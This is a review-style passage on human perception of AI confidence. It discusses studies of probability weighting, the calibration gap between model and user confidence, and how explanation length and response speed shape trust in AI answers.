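### Probability weighting

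Psychologists have another possible explanation for weak responses to high percentages. When people choose between gambles, they often act as if high probabilities were lower than they are, and low probabilities higher. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, describes this with a weighting function. The version they published in 1992 is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

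Here $p$ is the stated probability, $w(p)$ is the weight it gets in the decision, and $\gamma$ controls the distortion. If $\gamma$ is 1, there is none. From choices between gambles with money to win, Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\gamma$ at 0.61, which gives these weights:

| Stated probability | 10% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the decision | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

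If people treated an AI's accuracy like the odds in a gamble, 90% would count as about 71%. That could help explain why participants in the speed-dating experiment didn't always follow a model with a stated accuracy of 95%. This explanation fits the rest of the experiment less well, because the weights rise steadily from 60% to 95%, while participants behaved the same at 60% and 70% and only slightly differently above that. The weighting function also describes choices, which can differ from beliefs, since a person may know that 90% means nine in ten and still undervalue a 90% chance of a prize.

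Printing higher figures to offset the distortion would mislead anyone who took them literally. On this curve, a designer would have to print an accuracy of 80% as about 95% for users to treat it as 80%. The right adjustment would also vary from person to person, because people differ in how strongly they distort probabilities.

### Accuracy and confidence together

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) again used speed dating, telling participants the model's overall accuracy in the instructions and showing a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each prediction. Participants then made their final prediction and estimated the probability that the model's prediction was right. The experiment compared high and low levels of confidence, stated accuracy, and the accuracy participants observed over the first 20 of the 40 dates.

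It was hard to predict whether people would use the model's confidence or its overall accuracy. Confidence is more relevant to the prediction at hand, but Rechkemmer and Yin point out that models' raw confidence scores are often badly calibrated, which makes overall accuracy the safer guide. Higher confidence made people think a prediction was more likely to be right, but it didn't reliably make them follow the prediction or trust the model. Higher stated accuracy affected all three.

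Each question had only two answers, which may partly explain why confidence changed belief without changing behavior. A participant whose belief in the model's prediction rises from 60% to 70% should give the same answer as before. This doesn't explain why stated accuracy did change behavior. Perhaps people use overall accuracy to decide whether to listen to a model, and confidence to judge a prediction from a model they already listen to.

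The researchers varied confidence between models, and each participant worked with only one model. Participants may therefore have seen that model's confidence as a general trait, much like its accuracy. Confidence may affect behavior more when it differs between answers from the same system. He et al. describe an earlier experiment by Zhang et al. in which people switched to an AI's predictions more often when those predictions had high confidence scores.

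In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) varied the AI's confidence from case to case. In their experiment, 373 people judged whether ten short accounts of events such as car accidents were true, with help from a fictitious AI lie detector. The AI was 54% accurate for some participants and 89% accurate for others. Its verdict appeared on a slider from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth), where a position further from zero meant more confidence. Participants gave theirs on an identical slider.

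In the main analysis, people stayed about five points closer to the accurate AI on average, but the AI's accuracy hardly changed how they responded to its confidence. The researchers had expected people to stay closer to the accurate AI when it was more confident, and to ignore the inaccurate AI's confidence. A more complicated pattern, which also depended on whether the AI said "truth" or "lie", was statistically significant, but it disappeared when the researchers put back the participants they had excluded, most of whom had failed attention checks.

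Loconte and colleagues also measured the size of each disagreement regardless of its direction. The AI's accuracy affected this size only at the highest confidence level, where people disagreed with the inaccurate AI by a wider margin. This combined effect of accuracy and confidence explained less than 1% of the variation.

Surprisingly, people seemed to disagree more with the AI when it was more confident, especially when it said that someone was lying. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies and hesitate to accuse anyone. But the study's measure of disagreement could produce this result by itself. Suppose someone ignores the AI and puts every slider at +5, slightly on the side of truth. This person agrees exactly with an AI verdict of +5, but is 40 points away from +45 and 50 points away from −45. Their measured disagreement therefore grows with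 the AI's confidence, and grows most when the AI says that someone is lying.

The comparison between the two AIs avoids this problem because their verdicts were equally extreme. It suggests that people discount very confident claims a little more if the system has a poor record. The extra discounting was sensible here. If 0 on the slider means a 50% chance of being right and 50 means certainty, both AIs had an average confidence of about 75%, which is far too high for a system that is right 54% of the time. The researchers had also assigned the confidence levels at random, so more confident verdicts were no more reliable.

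People relied too little on the better AI, as they had on the system for judging loans. With its help, they separated true from false accounts with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone.

### Naming the reference class

A message can also combine a confidence level with the record behind it. Zukerman and Maruf compared their two heart-disease messages, a plain "90% confident" and a version that added a count of 180 out of 200 residents "like you". Even the plain version began "Based on its past performance", so both messages mentioned a track record. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding a count and naming the reference class, but it can't show how people read "the AI is 90% confident" with no mention of the past.

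The 86 participants imagined being four different residents. Each time, they guessed whether the resident was at risk, saw the AI's prediction with its reasons, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to accept it. They then saw a message about the AI's confidence and rated it again. One group of 29 saw only plain messages, a group of 28 saw only messages with counts, and another 29 saw the plain message followed by the one with the count. In the first two groups, the ratings changed as follows:

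| AI's confidence | Plain message | Message with the count |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.43 | +0.57 |
| 65% | −0.14 | −0.38 |

The percentage had a clear effect, but the wording didn't. Averaged over both percentages, acceptance rose by 0.15 points with the plain message and 0.10 with the count. In the table, people seem to have responded more strongly to the percentage when they saw the count, but with fewer than 30 people in each group this could be chance. In the group that saw both messages, acceptance was about 0.3 points higher after the count (p = 0.06), but the count always came second, so the order may have contributed.

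Stating 65% made people less willing to accept a prediction, even though 65% is better than a coin toss. Zukerman and Maruf suggest that confidence has to be high before it increases acceptance. People may also have assumed at first that the AI was right more than 65% of the time. Whether 65% is good depends on how easy the task is. The researchers invented the percentages in the messages. The model behind the scenarios was right about 69% of the time on new cases, but always predicting "not at risk" would have been right 68% of the time. Neither message mentioned such a baseline.

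Whether the AI agreed with participants' own guesses affected their acceptance more than any message did. Before the first two groups saw a confidence figure, their acceptance averaged 5.85 when the AI agreed with their guess and 4.00 when it didn't.

Class size had a less certain effect. In the group that saw only counts, acceptance rose by 0.43 points when the class had 200 residents and fell by 0.23 when it had 20. Considering class size makes sense because 18 right out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 68% to 99%, while 180 out of 200 narrows the range to about 85–94%. But a small class should also make a 65% rate less discouraging, since that figure is just as uncertain.

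The design makes this effect hard to interpret. Participants saw only four of the eight possible combinations. The class of 200 always came with 90% confidence that a resident was at risk or 65% confidence that a resident was not, and the class of 20 always came with 65% confidence that a resident was at risk or 90% confidence that a resident was not. If people respond more strongly to a percentage attached to bad news, the results would look the same even if nobody noticed the class size. In the group that saw both messages, class size had no significant effect.

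Participants who saw counts also said whether the number of similar people, the percentage of correct predictions or both had prompted their decision. Their answers would be the most direct evidence of which information people think they use, but the paper doesn't report them.

The wording had its largest effect on people's stated preferences. Zukerman and Maruf asked participants who saw one kind of message whether it would improve the AI's explanation. They asked those who saw both kinds which would improve it more, with "either" and "none" also allowed as answers.

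| The message would make the explanation… | Plain, seen alone | Count, seen alone | Chose plain | Chose count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more complete | 76% | 89% | 12% | 78% |
| more relevant or less misleading | 75% | 66% | 7% | 72% |
| more helpful for understanding the AI's reasoning | 77% | 82% | 15% | 73% |
| better for deciding whether to accept the prediction | 79% | 89% | 9% | 78% |

The groups that saw only one message did not differ significantly. The large preference appeared only when people could compare the two messages. The message with the count also included the percentage, so its only disadvantage was its length.

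On this evidence, naming the reference class changes which message people prefer when they see both. It hasn't clearly changed whether they accept a prediction, although a larger experiment might find a modest effect. Its effect on understanding is unknown, because people reported only whether the message seemed helpful. Nearly three-quarters of the answers in the comparison said the count helped people understand the AI's reasoning, but a count shows how often similar predictions were right, not why the AI made this one. To test understanding directly, researchers could show each person one message and ask whether the 90% applies equally to a resident who smokes and one who doesn't.

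## The gap between model confidence and users' confidence

Assistants usually reply without a percentage, so users have to judge from the prose how likely an answer is to be correct. Steyvers and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025) measured how well people do this and compared their estimates with the model's own token probabilities. Participants never saw a confidence figure, so the results show what users infer from an explanation but don't show how they interpret a statement like "90% confident".

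### Judging an answer by its explanation

The 301 participants were native English speakers living in the United States, with a median age of 34. Some judged multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 to questions from MMLU, a collection of 14,042 exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. Others judged short trivia answers from GPT-4o mini, which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o.

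The researchers chose 350 questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, on ten topics, and 336 of 5,000 trivia questions for GPT-4o mini. They selected each set so that the model's confidence in its answers was spread about evenly from low to high.

After a model answered a question, the researchers prompted it again with its answer and asked for an explanation. Each participant judged 40 answers based on the question and this explanation. Participants chose their own answers only for the exam questions, because the researchers didn't want to tempt anyone to look up answers to the trivia questions.

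*The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example of what participants saw. One question asks which of four chemical compounds has the wrong name. GPT-3.5 chose iron(III) nitrate, and explained that the compound's correct name is iron(III) nitrate, not iron(II) nitrate. That is the name the question had used, so the explanation shows that the answer is wrong. A careful reader could notice this without knowing any chemistry, but someone skimming could miss it among the Roman numerals, a remark about oxidation states and a firm conclusion.

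### How large the gaps were

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default.

| | GPT-3.5, exams | PaLM2, exams | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| ECE of model confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE of human confidence | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| AUC of model confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
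| AUC of human confidence | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |

The *calibration gap* is the difference between how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well people's confidence in the model matches that accuracy. Measured by expected calibration error (ECE), the gap was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM2. Both models were somewhat overconfident, and people were much too confident in them.

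For trivia, the gap was only 0.024, although the paper describes the model's error as much lower in all three cases. Despite the small difference, the errors were in opposite directions. GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident (its answers were right more often than its token probabilities implied), while people often overestimated it. On a related measure that counts only overconfidence, the model scored 0.008 and people scored 0.084.

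The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well model confidence and human confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. It was large for all three models. Human confidence had an AUC of about 0.60, not much better than chance, while model confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78.

The printed AUC formula counts ties as zero, which could have exaggerated this gap. If a tenth of the pairs were ties, counting them as half would raise people's AUC by 0.05 but still leave a gap of about 0.1 or more. The paper also says it followed the Mann–Whitney approach, which normally counts ties as half, so the printed formula may just be a simplification.

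People who thought they knew a subject were about as good at judging the model's answers as people who didn't. At the end of the study, participants estimated what share of similar questions they would get right on each topic. For GPT-3.5, those who estimated more than 50% had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, and the two groups had almost the same calibration error.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a model with informative token probabilities would write explanations that don't express its uncertainty. Developers train chatbots on people's choices between replies, and people prefer long, detailed explanations, so the training may favor convincing ones. Alternatively, a model that has already given an answer may continue with the words most likely to follow it, which usually support that answer. If so, the experiment probably strengthened the effect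 by giving the model its earlier answer and asking it to explain. A model that works through a problem before answering might express more of its uncertainty.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The second experiment tested whether different wording would help. The researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, and 179 new participants judged the results. (The explanations also varied in length.)

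People responded strongly to the wording. According to the earlier version of the paper, average human confidence was 77% for GPT-3.5's default explanations and 52% for its "not sure" ones. For PaLM2 it was 75% and 48%. These drops are about a quarter of the scale, while the difference between high and low confidence in Warren and colleagues' screenshot experiment was about 4%. The effect was probably larger partly because Steyvers's participants saw all three wordings over 40 questions and could compare them, while Warren's saw a single screenshot. The doubt was also expressed throughout the explanation rather than in a line underneath it.

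The wording helps only if it appears with the right answers. The researchers therefore defined a rule that chooses the wording from the model confidence $p$:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{“not sure”} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{“somewhat sure”} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{“sure”} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

For GPT-3.5, the thresholds $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with a model confidence of 0.60 gets the "not sure" wording. The thresholds were 0.50 and 0.70 for PaLM2, and 0.50 and 0.60 for GPT-4o mini.

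No participant used a system that followed this rule. In the experiment, each question appeared about equally often with each wording, whatever the model confidence. The researchers then kept only the estimates where the wording happened to be the one that the rule would have chosen, or about a third of the total. Those estimates were better than the ones from the first experiment:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
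|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of human confidence, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE of human confidence, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC of human confidence, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
| AUC of human confidence, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The discrimination gap shrank by about two-thirds for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM2. On trivia, people's calibration error fell below the model's, which was 0.141.

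These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. Across all the thresholds they tried, GPT-3.5's AUC averaged 0.649 and its ECE averaged 0.203, so a little over half of the improvement remained. A developer who set the thresholds in advance could probably expect results between the average and the best case.

A real system might do better or worse than the simulation. In most of what participants read, the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence, so they had no reason to think it was informative. Users of a system that followed the rule could learn that "not sure" answers were often wrong and take the phrase more seriously, or they could get used to it and stop noticing it.

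People who saw the "not sure" version might have responded to the model's arguments against its own answer rather than to its expression of doubt. The prompt asked the model to explain why it wasn't sure, which invites such arguments. One short explanation began by doubting answer A and ended by saying that the correct answer was D. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure. The AUC with matched wording was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular prompt.

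People got better at judging the model's answers, but their own answers didn't improve. Across both experiments, people who worked with GPT-3.5 got 51% of the exam questions right, compared with 52% for the model, and the matching rule didn't raise their score. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. A warning is most useful to people who can look up the answer, as they could have outside the laboratory, but the experiment gave them no other source.

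A percentage could in principle convey the model's confidence more precisely than the three phrases. The study didn't test percentages, so it can't show whether people would lower their estimates as much for "50% confident" as they did for "I am not sure".

### Were the questions unfairly hard?

The main objection to the calibration gap is that the researchers chose an unusual mix of questions. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 that participants saw.

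A participant might know from experience that a chatbot gets about 85% of trivia questions right, be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones, and so say 85% every time. This person would be perfectly calibrated on the full set of questions, with an ECE of zero, but would have an ECE of 0.22 on the chosen questions, more than the 0.165 that real participants scored. The choice of questions alone could therefore make someone with sensible expectations look badly overconfident.

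The choice also favored the model in the comparison. If answers with a model confidence of 60% are right 60% of the time, that stays true however many of them the researchers include. But people who can't see the model's confidence can only guess how many of the questions are hard, so the selection can affect how well calibrated they appear.

Psychologists had a similar argument in the 1990s about people's confidence in their own answers. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that people judge their knowledge well if the questions are a representative sample from a reference class they know. For example, someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger can use a clue, such as whether only one of them has a team in the top soccer league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the one with the team was larger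 in 91% of such pairs. Being 91% sure is then exactly right, unless the quiz writer favors pairs where the clue fails. Koriat (2017) explains that supporters of this view blame overconfidence on researchers who pick too many difficult or misleading questions.

A fluent, detailed explanation may likewise be a clue that an answer is correct. If most fluent explanations in everyday use come with correct answers, trusting them is reasonable, but that trust misleads people in an experiment full of doubtful answers.

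Critics replied that representative questions were just easier, and that people are usually overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that difficulty didn't explain the whole difference between representative and selected questions. They also found that the pattern of hard and easy questions nearly disappeared after they corrected for two statistical effects, one of which is that errors near the end of a scale can go in only one direction. These studies show that the objection is serious, but they don't show how much of Steyvers's result it explains, because they concerned people's own answers to two-option questions.

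Comparing average confidence with the model's accuracy gives a rough idea:

| | Average human confidence | Accuracy on chosen questions | Accuracy on full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 55% | 63% |
| PaLM2 | 75% | 50% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | at most about 80% | 63% | 85% |

The last average is an upper limit of 79.5%, calculated by adding the expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5 points to the average accuracy of 63%. Average confidence can't exceed average accuracy by more than the ECE, because the ECE averages the absolute differences between confidence and accuracy across all bins, so positive and negative differences don't cancel.

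The objection explains almost none of the overconfidence in PaLM2, since the model was hardly more accurate on the full set of questions. It could explain 8 of the 22 points of overconfidence in GPT-3.5, and all of the overconfidence on trivia. If people had been as confident on average about the full set of trivia questions, they would have underestimated the model by at least five points. But they might well have been more confident about easier questions, so their true error could go either way.

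Even the full MMLU set consists of exam questions, which aren't what people normally ask a chatbot. A person who uses an assistant for recipes and emails may have good reason to expect more than 63% of its answers to be right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the set also depends on the prompt, and rose to 71% when the prompt began with five solved examples. UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, announced that people "generally overestimate" the accuracy of language models, but the study supports this only for hard exam questions.

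The objection applies much less to the discrimination gap. Expecting too much of a model raises all of a person's estimates, but AUC depends only on their order. The choice of questions also didn't inflate the models' AUC, since on the full sets it was about the same or higher, at 0.78 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for PaLM2 and 0.85 for GPT-4o mini.

To find out whether users overestimate assistants in everyday use, researchers could take a random sample of questions that people had really asked, have those people estimate the chance that each answer was right, and then grade the answers. If average confidence matched average accuracy, users' general expectations would be sound, and confidence figures would mainly help them identify answers that were more or less reliable than usual. If users' confidence was still too high, they would also need to trust the assistant less overall.

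Such a study would have to be large, because models make few mistakes on ordinary questions. If a model is right 85% of the time, a person who judges 40 answers will see only about six wrong ones, too few for a reliable AUC. Steyvers and colleagues have published their data, so an easier first step would be to weight each estimate by how common its level of model confidence is in the full set. This would correct the mix of exam and trivia questions, but they still wouldn't be everyday questions.

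### Does the gap persist with newer models?

Steyvers and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's answers between August and October 2023, and PaLM2's in January 2024. Nobody seems to have directly repeated the experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. One obstacle is that researchers have lost access to token probabilities. They could use the percentages that models write instead, but these are still too high on average, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). Using them might therefore make the gap between model confidence and users' confidence look smaller.

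The closest study is Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. It used DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, and mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people.

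Participants said only whether an answer was right or wrong, without giving a probability. Their judgments can still be turned into an AUC, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + a_{\text{right}} - a_{\text{wrong}}}{2}$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | AUC |
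|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.531 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.605 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.575 |
| An explanation in favor of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.580 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.604 |

These values are close to the 0.59 to 0.60 that people scored with the older models, so people still seem to have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones when they can't check the answers themselves. A yes-or-no judgment is cruder than a probability, so probabilities might have given a slightly higher AUC. Palod and colleagues didn't measure DeepSeek R1's confidence, so the size of the discrimination gap is unknown.

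The paper argues that reasoning and one-sided explanations in favor of the answer persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Its figures only partly support this. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by 4. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left wrong ones unchanged, as a helpful explanation should. But each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so differences of a few points, including the apparent benefit of showing arguments on both sides, could easily be chance.

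Knowing the specific problem seems to matter more than feeling knowledgeable about the subject. Among people who saw only DeepSeek R1's answer, those who said they knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who didn't know how to solve the problem. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly reports that, without feedback, models changed participants' minds 89% of the time in an experiment where participants began unsure, and 44% of the time in one where they began confident.

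*Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a more extreme case of overestimation. Students compared answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini to problems about digital circuits. On seven of the problems, no model gave a fully correct answer, but 68% of the students' judgments labeled a wrong answer as correct. The researchers counted which model each student thought had produced the correct answer. If students had to name one, the format itself encouraged the mistake. The study also can't show whether students would have recognized a fully correct answer to those seven problems, since they never saw one.

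People judge an AI's answers better when they can check them. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants could open sources and search the web. They were significantly more confident in the AI's right answers than in its wrong ones, whether or not they saw uncertainty figures.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a clearer benefit from explanations on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which mostly require careful reading and reasoning. A reader can check an argument about a passage more easily than a claim about chemistry. People who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its mistakes. They got 72.5% of the questions right, while the AI got 60%. People who saw the AI's predicted probabilities instead got 47.0% right, about the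 same as the 48.5% for people who saw only its answers.

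## How length and speed change the confidence users see

People who can't check an answer have to go by other signs, such as its length and the time it took to arrive, which they always have. Both can affect how likely people think the answer is to be right, or how sure they think the AI is.

### Longer explanations

In the experiment that varied how sure the explanations sounded, Steyvers and colleagues also varied how long the explanations were. They gave the model no instruction about length for the long version and told it to use as few words as possible for the short one. The briefest version gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Each question appeared about equally often at each length.

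| Median number of words | Long | Short | Statement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exams | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM2, exams | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 95 | 24 | 9 |

People thought answers with long explanations were more likely to be right than answers with short ones, and trusted the bare statements least. The paper reports the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

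$$\text{BF} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{there is a difference})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{there is no difference})}$$

A Bayes factor of 1 favors neither hypothesis. The factor for long against short explanations was 25, so the results were 25 times as likely if there was a difference as if there was none. Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 96% sure that there is a difference. The factor for short explanations against bare statements was over 100, which would make the same person more than 99% sure. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, so even a small effect can have a large Bayes factor if there is enough data.

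Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the results were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. People who saw only a bare statement had no reasoning to assess, so they must have relied mostly on what they knew or could guess about the question.

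Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. A reader who checks every step of a longer explanation and finds no mistake should feel surer, but would also catch more of the wrong answers, and participants didn't. Steyvers and colleagues mention a similar bias in scientific peer review, where people find longer reviews more persuasive even when the extra length adds no information.

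Some of the effect may come from seeing any reason at all. The evidence for a difference was strongest between bare statements and short explanations, which add a reason. Long explanations can also contradict the doubt they express. For one question in the paper, about two carts that collide and stick together, the short "not sure" explanation gives a reason to doubt that the carts have the same velocity afterwards. The long one also begins with doubt, but ends by stating that the velocities would be the same.

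### Do medium-length answers help people catch mistakes?

Even if long explanations make people too confident, shorter answers are not simply safer, according to the results of *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 24 people, mostly professionals in fields such as finance and healthcare, judged 15 answers that ChatGPT had written to questions from a critical thinking test. One question asked whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies depends on an assumption about the past. Each answer gave step-by-step reasoning and then a yes-or-no conclusion, and the researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of them.

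The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length. The table gives estimates from their statistical model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught the mistake in a wrong answer | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Accepted a right answer | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

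The evidence that medium answers are best is weak. The seven wrong answers were divided among three lengths, leaving only two or three of each, and every question came with one answer of one length. If a medium answer happened to contain an especially obvious mistake, the result would look the same. The analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others, but it can't do this reliably with so few questions. It apparently didn't allow for some participants being better judges than others, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

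The planted mistakes were also unusual because the researchers changed only the conclusion. The reasoning still supported the right answer, so participants could catch the mistake by noticing the contradiction. One wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". When a chatbot makes its own mistake, its reasoning is more likely to support the wrong answer, so a length that makes contradictions easy to spot may not help users catch the mistake.

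The results from Friedman and colleagues neither confirm nor contradict the length effect that Steyvers and colleagues found. If half the answers had been wrong, people would have accepted about 74% of both the short and the long ones, so longer answers didn't clearly gain more trust. But even the shortest answer had 42 words, more than a typical short explanation in the larger experiment. The same conversion used for the DeepSeek R1 judgments gives an AUC of 0.48 for short answers, 0.68 for medium ones and 0.55 for long ones, the last of which is close to the 0.54 that Steyvers and colleagues found. To find out whether medium length helps, researchers could write short, medium and long versions of each answer and show each person one at random.

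### The same choices seem more confident from an AI

The experiments on length measured whether people believed an answer. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) report seven experiments on attributed confidence, or how sure people think the AI is. They published their plans for each experiment before running it.

In the first experiment, people looked at pairs of grainy images and picked the one that contained faint stripes. They then watched another participant and a robot do the same task, one after the other. After each choice, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how confident they thought the person or robot had been. The same rules generated both sets of choices, so the person and the robot were equally accurate and fast. People still rated the robot as more confident.

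| Experiment | Participants | Task | AI | Person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Find the stripes | 54.2 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 109 | Find the stripes, at a machine-like speed | 64.2 | 52.1 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 56 | Find the stripes, AI called an "algorithm" | 56.8 | 48.0 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 59 | Say which country has more (or fewer) people | 63.2 | 59.1 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 60 | Name the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 | −0.4 |

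The difference was smaller for the quiz about populations, the task most like asking a chatbot a question. It disappeared for recognizing emotions, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be good at it. In that experiment, participants rated whichever they watched second, the human or the algorithm, about four points more confident. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that the algorithm seemed more confident when participants had first seen humans make surprising choices. A simpler explanation is that ratings drifted upwards during the experiment.

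In the fifth experiment, 52 people chose first and then saw another participant's or an algorithm's choice as advice. When the advice disagreed with them, they switched about 30% of the time overall. The odds of switching were about four times higher when the advice came from the algorithm. Participants weren't asked about confidence, so the experiment can't show that attributed confidence explains the difference.

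Colombatto and Fleming call the difference an "illusion of confidence", because people perceived identical behavior differently. But participants may have been right to expect an AI to be surer of itself than a person, since language models tend to write percentages that are too high. The danger is that people will take high confidence as a sign of accuracy. In the first five experiments, participants rated the AI as more competent than the equally accurate person, by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, and as more trustworthy, by 0.3 to 0.7.

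People may also reason in the other direction and assume that a competent AI must be confident. The seventh experiment tested this by having 57 people watch two algorithms, with feedback after every choice. One was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. People then watched both again without feedback, when the two were equally accurate, at about 65%. They still rated the confidence of the previously better algorithm at 59 on average, compared with 55 for the other.

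People partly infer how sure an AI is from how often it has been right, which mixes the conviction reading with the track-record reading. The effect was small, since a 25-point difference in accuracy changed attributed confidence by less than four points. Colombatto and Fleming suggest telling users a system's overall accuracy to keep them from attributing too much confidence to it. Given these results, that figure might have little effect, and a high one would make the system seem surer.

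These robots and algorithms only picked one of a few options, whereas a chatbot writes sentences. Its wording probably matters more than the label "AI" to how confident users think it is. In the first experiment, the difference in attributed confidence between AI and person also shrank as people watched more choices. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may have lost most of this initial bias, or may have replaced it with expectations about that particular chatbot.

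### Fast answers seem surer

Colombatto and Fleming also found that people attributed more confidence to faster choices. Each extra second appears to have lowered attributed confidence by about 10 points in the first stripes experiment, 6 in the population quiz and 4.5 in the emotion task. So in the quiz, a one-second delay affected attributed confidence more than whether an algorithm or a person had answered.

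People tend to answer faster when they are sure, so speed is a reasonable clue to their confidence. It is a worse clue with a chatbot, whose delay can depend on how busy the servers are. But participants relied on speed slightly more when they judged the robot than when they judged the person. In the first experiment, an extra second lowered the confidence they attributed to the robot by 11 points, compared with 9 for the person.

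People also judged speed relative to the choices they had just seen. A choice seemed more confident if the one before it had been slow, and even a slow choice five choices earlier had a small effect. Chatbot users may do the same, so a five-second wait could look like hesitation from an assistant that usually answers in one second but seem quick from one that usually takes twenty.

### Slow answers seem more thoughtful

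A delay can also improve people's opinion of an answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people complete three tasks with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and half did advice tasks, such as helping a coworker who struggles to focus at home. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at the same speed for everyone.

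The researchers chose these delays partly from older research on computers. People can keep their train of thought during a wait of one or two seconds, but their attention tends to drift after about ten. Twenty seconds is realistic for a model that reasons before it answers.

People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited 9 or 20. Participants often took the wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating, although long waits sometimes frustrated them or made them doubt its reliability. The software was holding the reply back, so the AI was not deliberating during the extra wait.

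A slow answer can seem both more thoughtful and less sure. A doctor who pauses before naming a diagnosis, for example, may be thinking hard because the case is uncertain. Tan and colleagues' results therefore may not conflict with the finding that fast choices look more confident, since they measured thoughtfulness and usefulness, while Colombatto and Fleming measured confidence.

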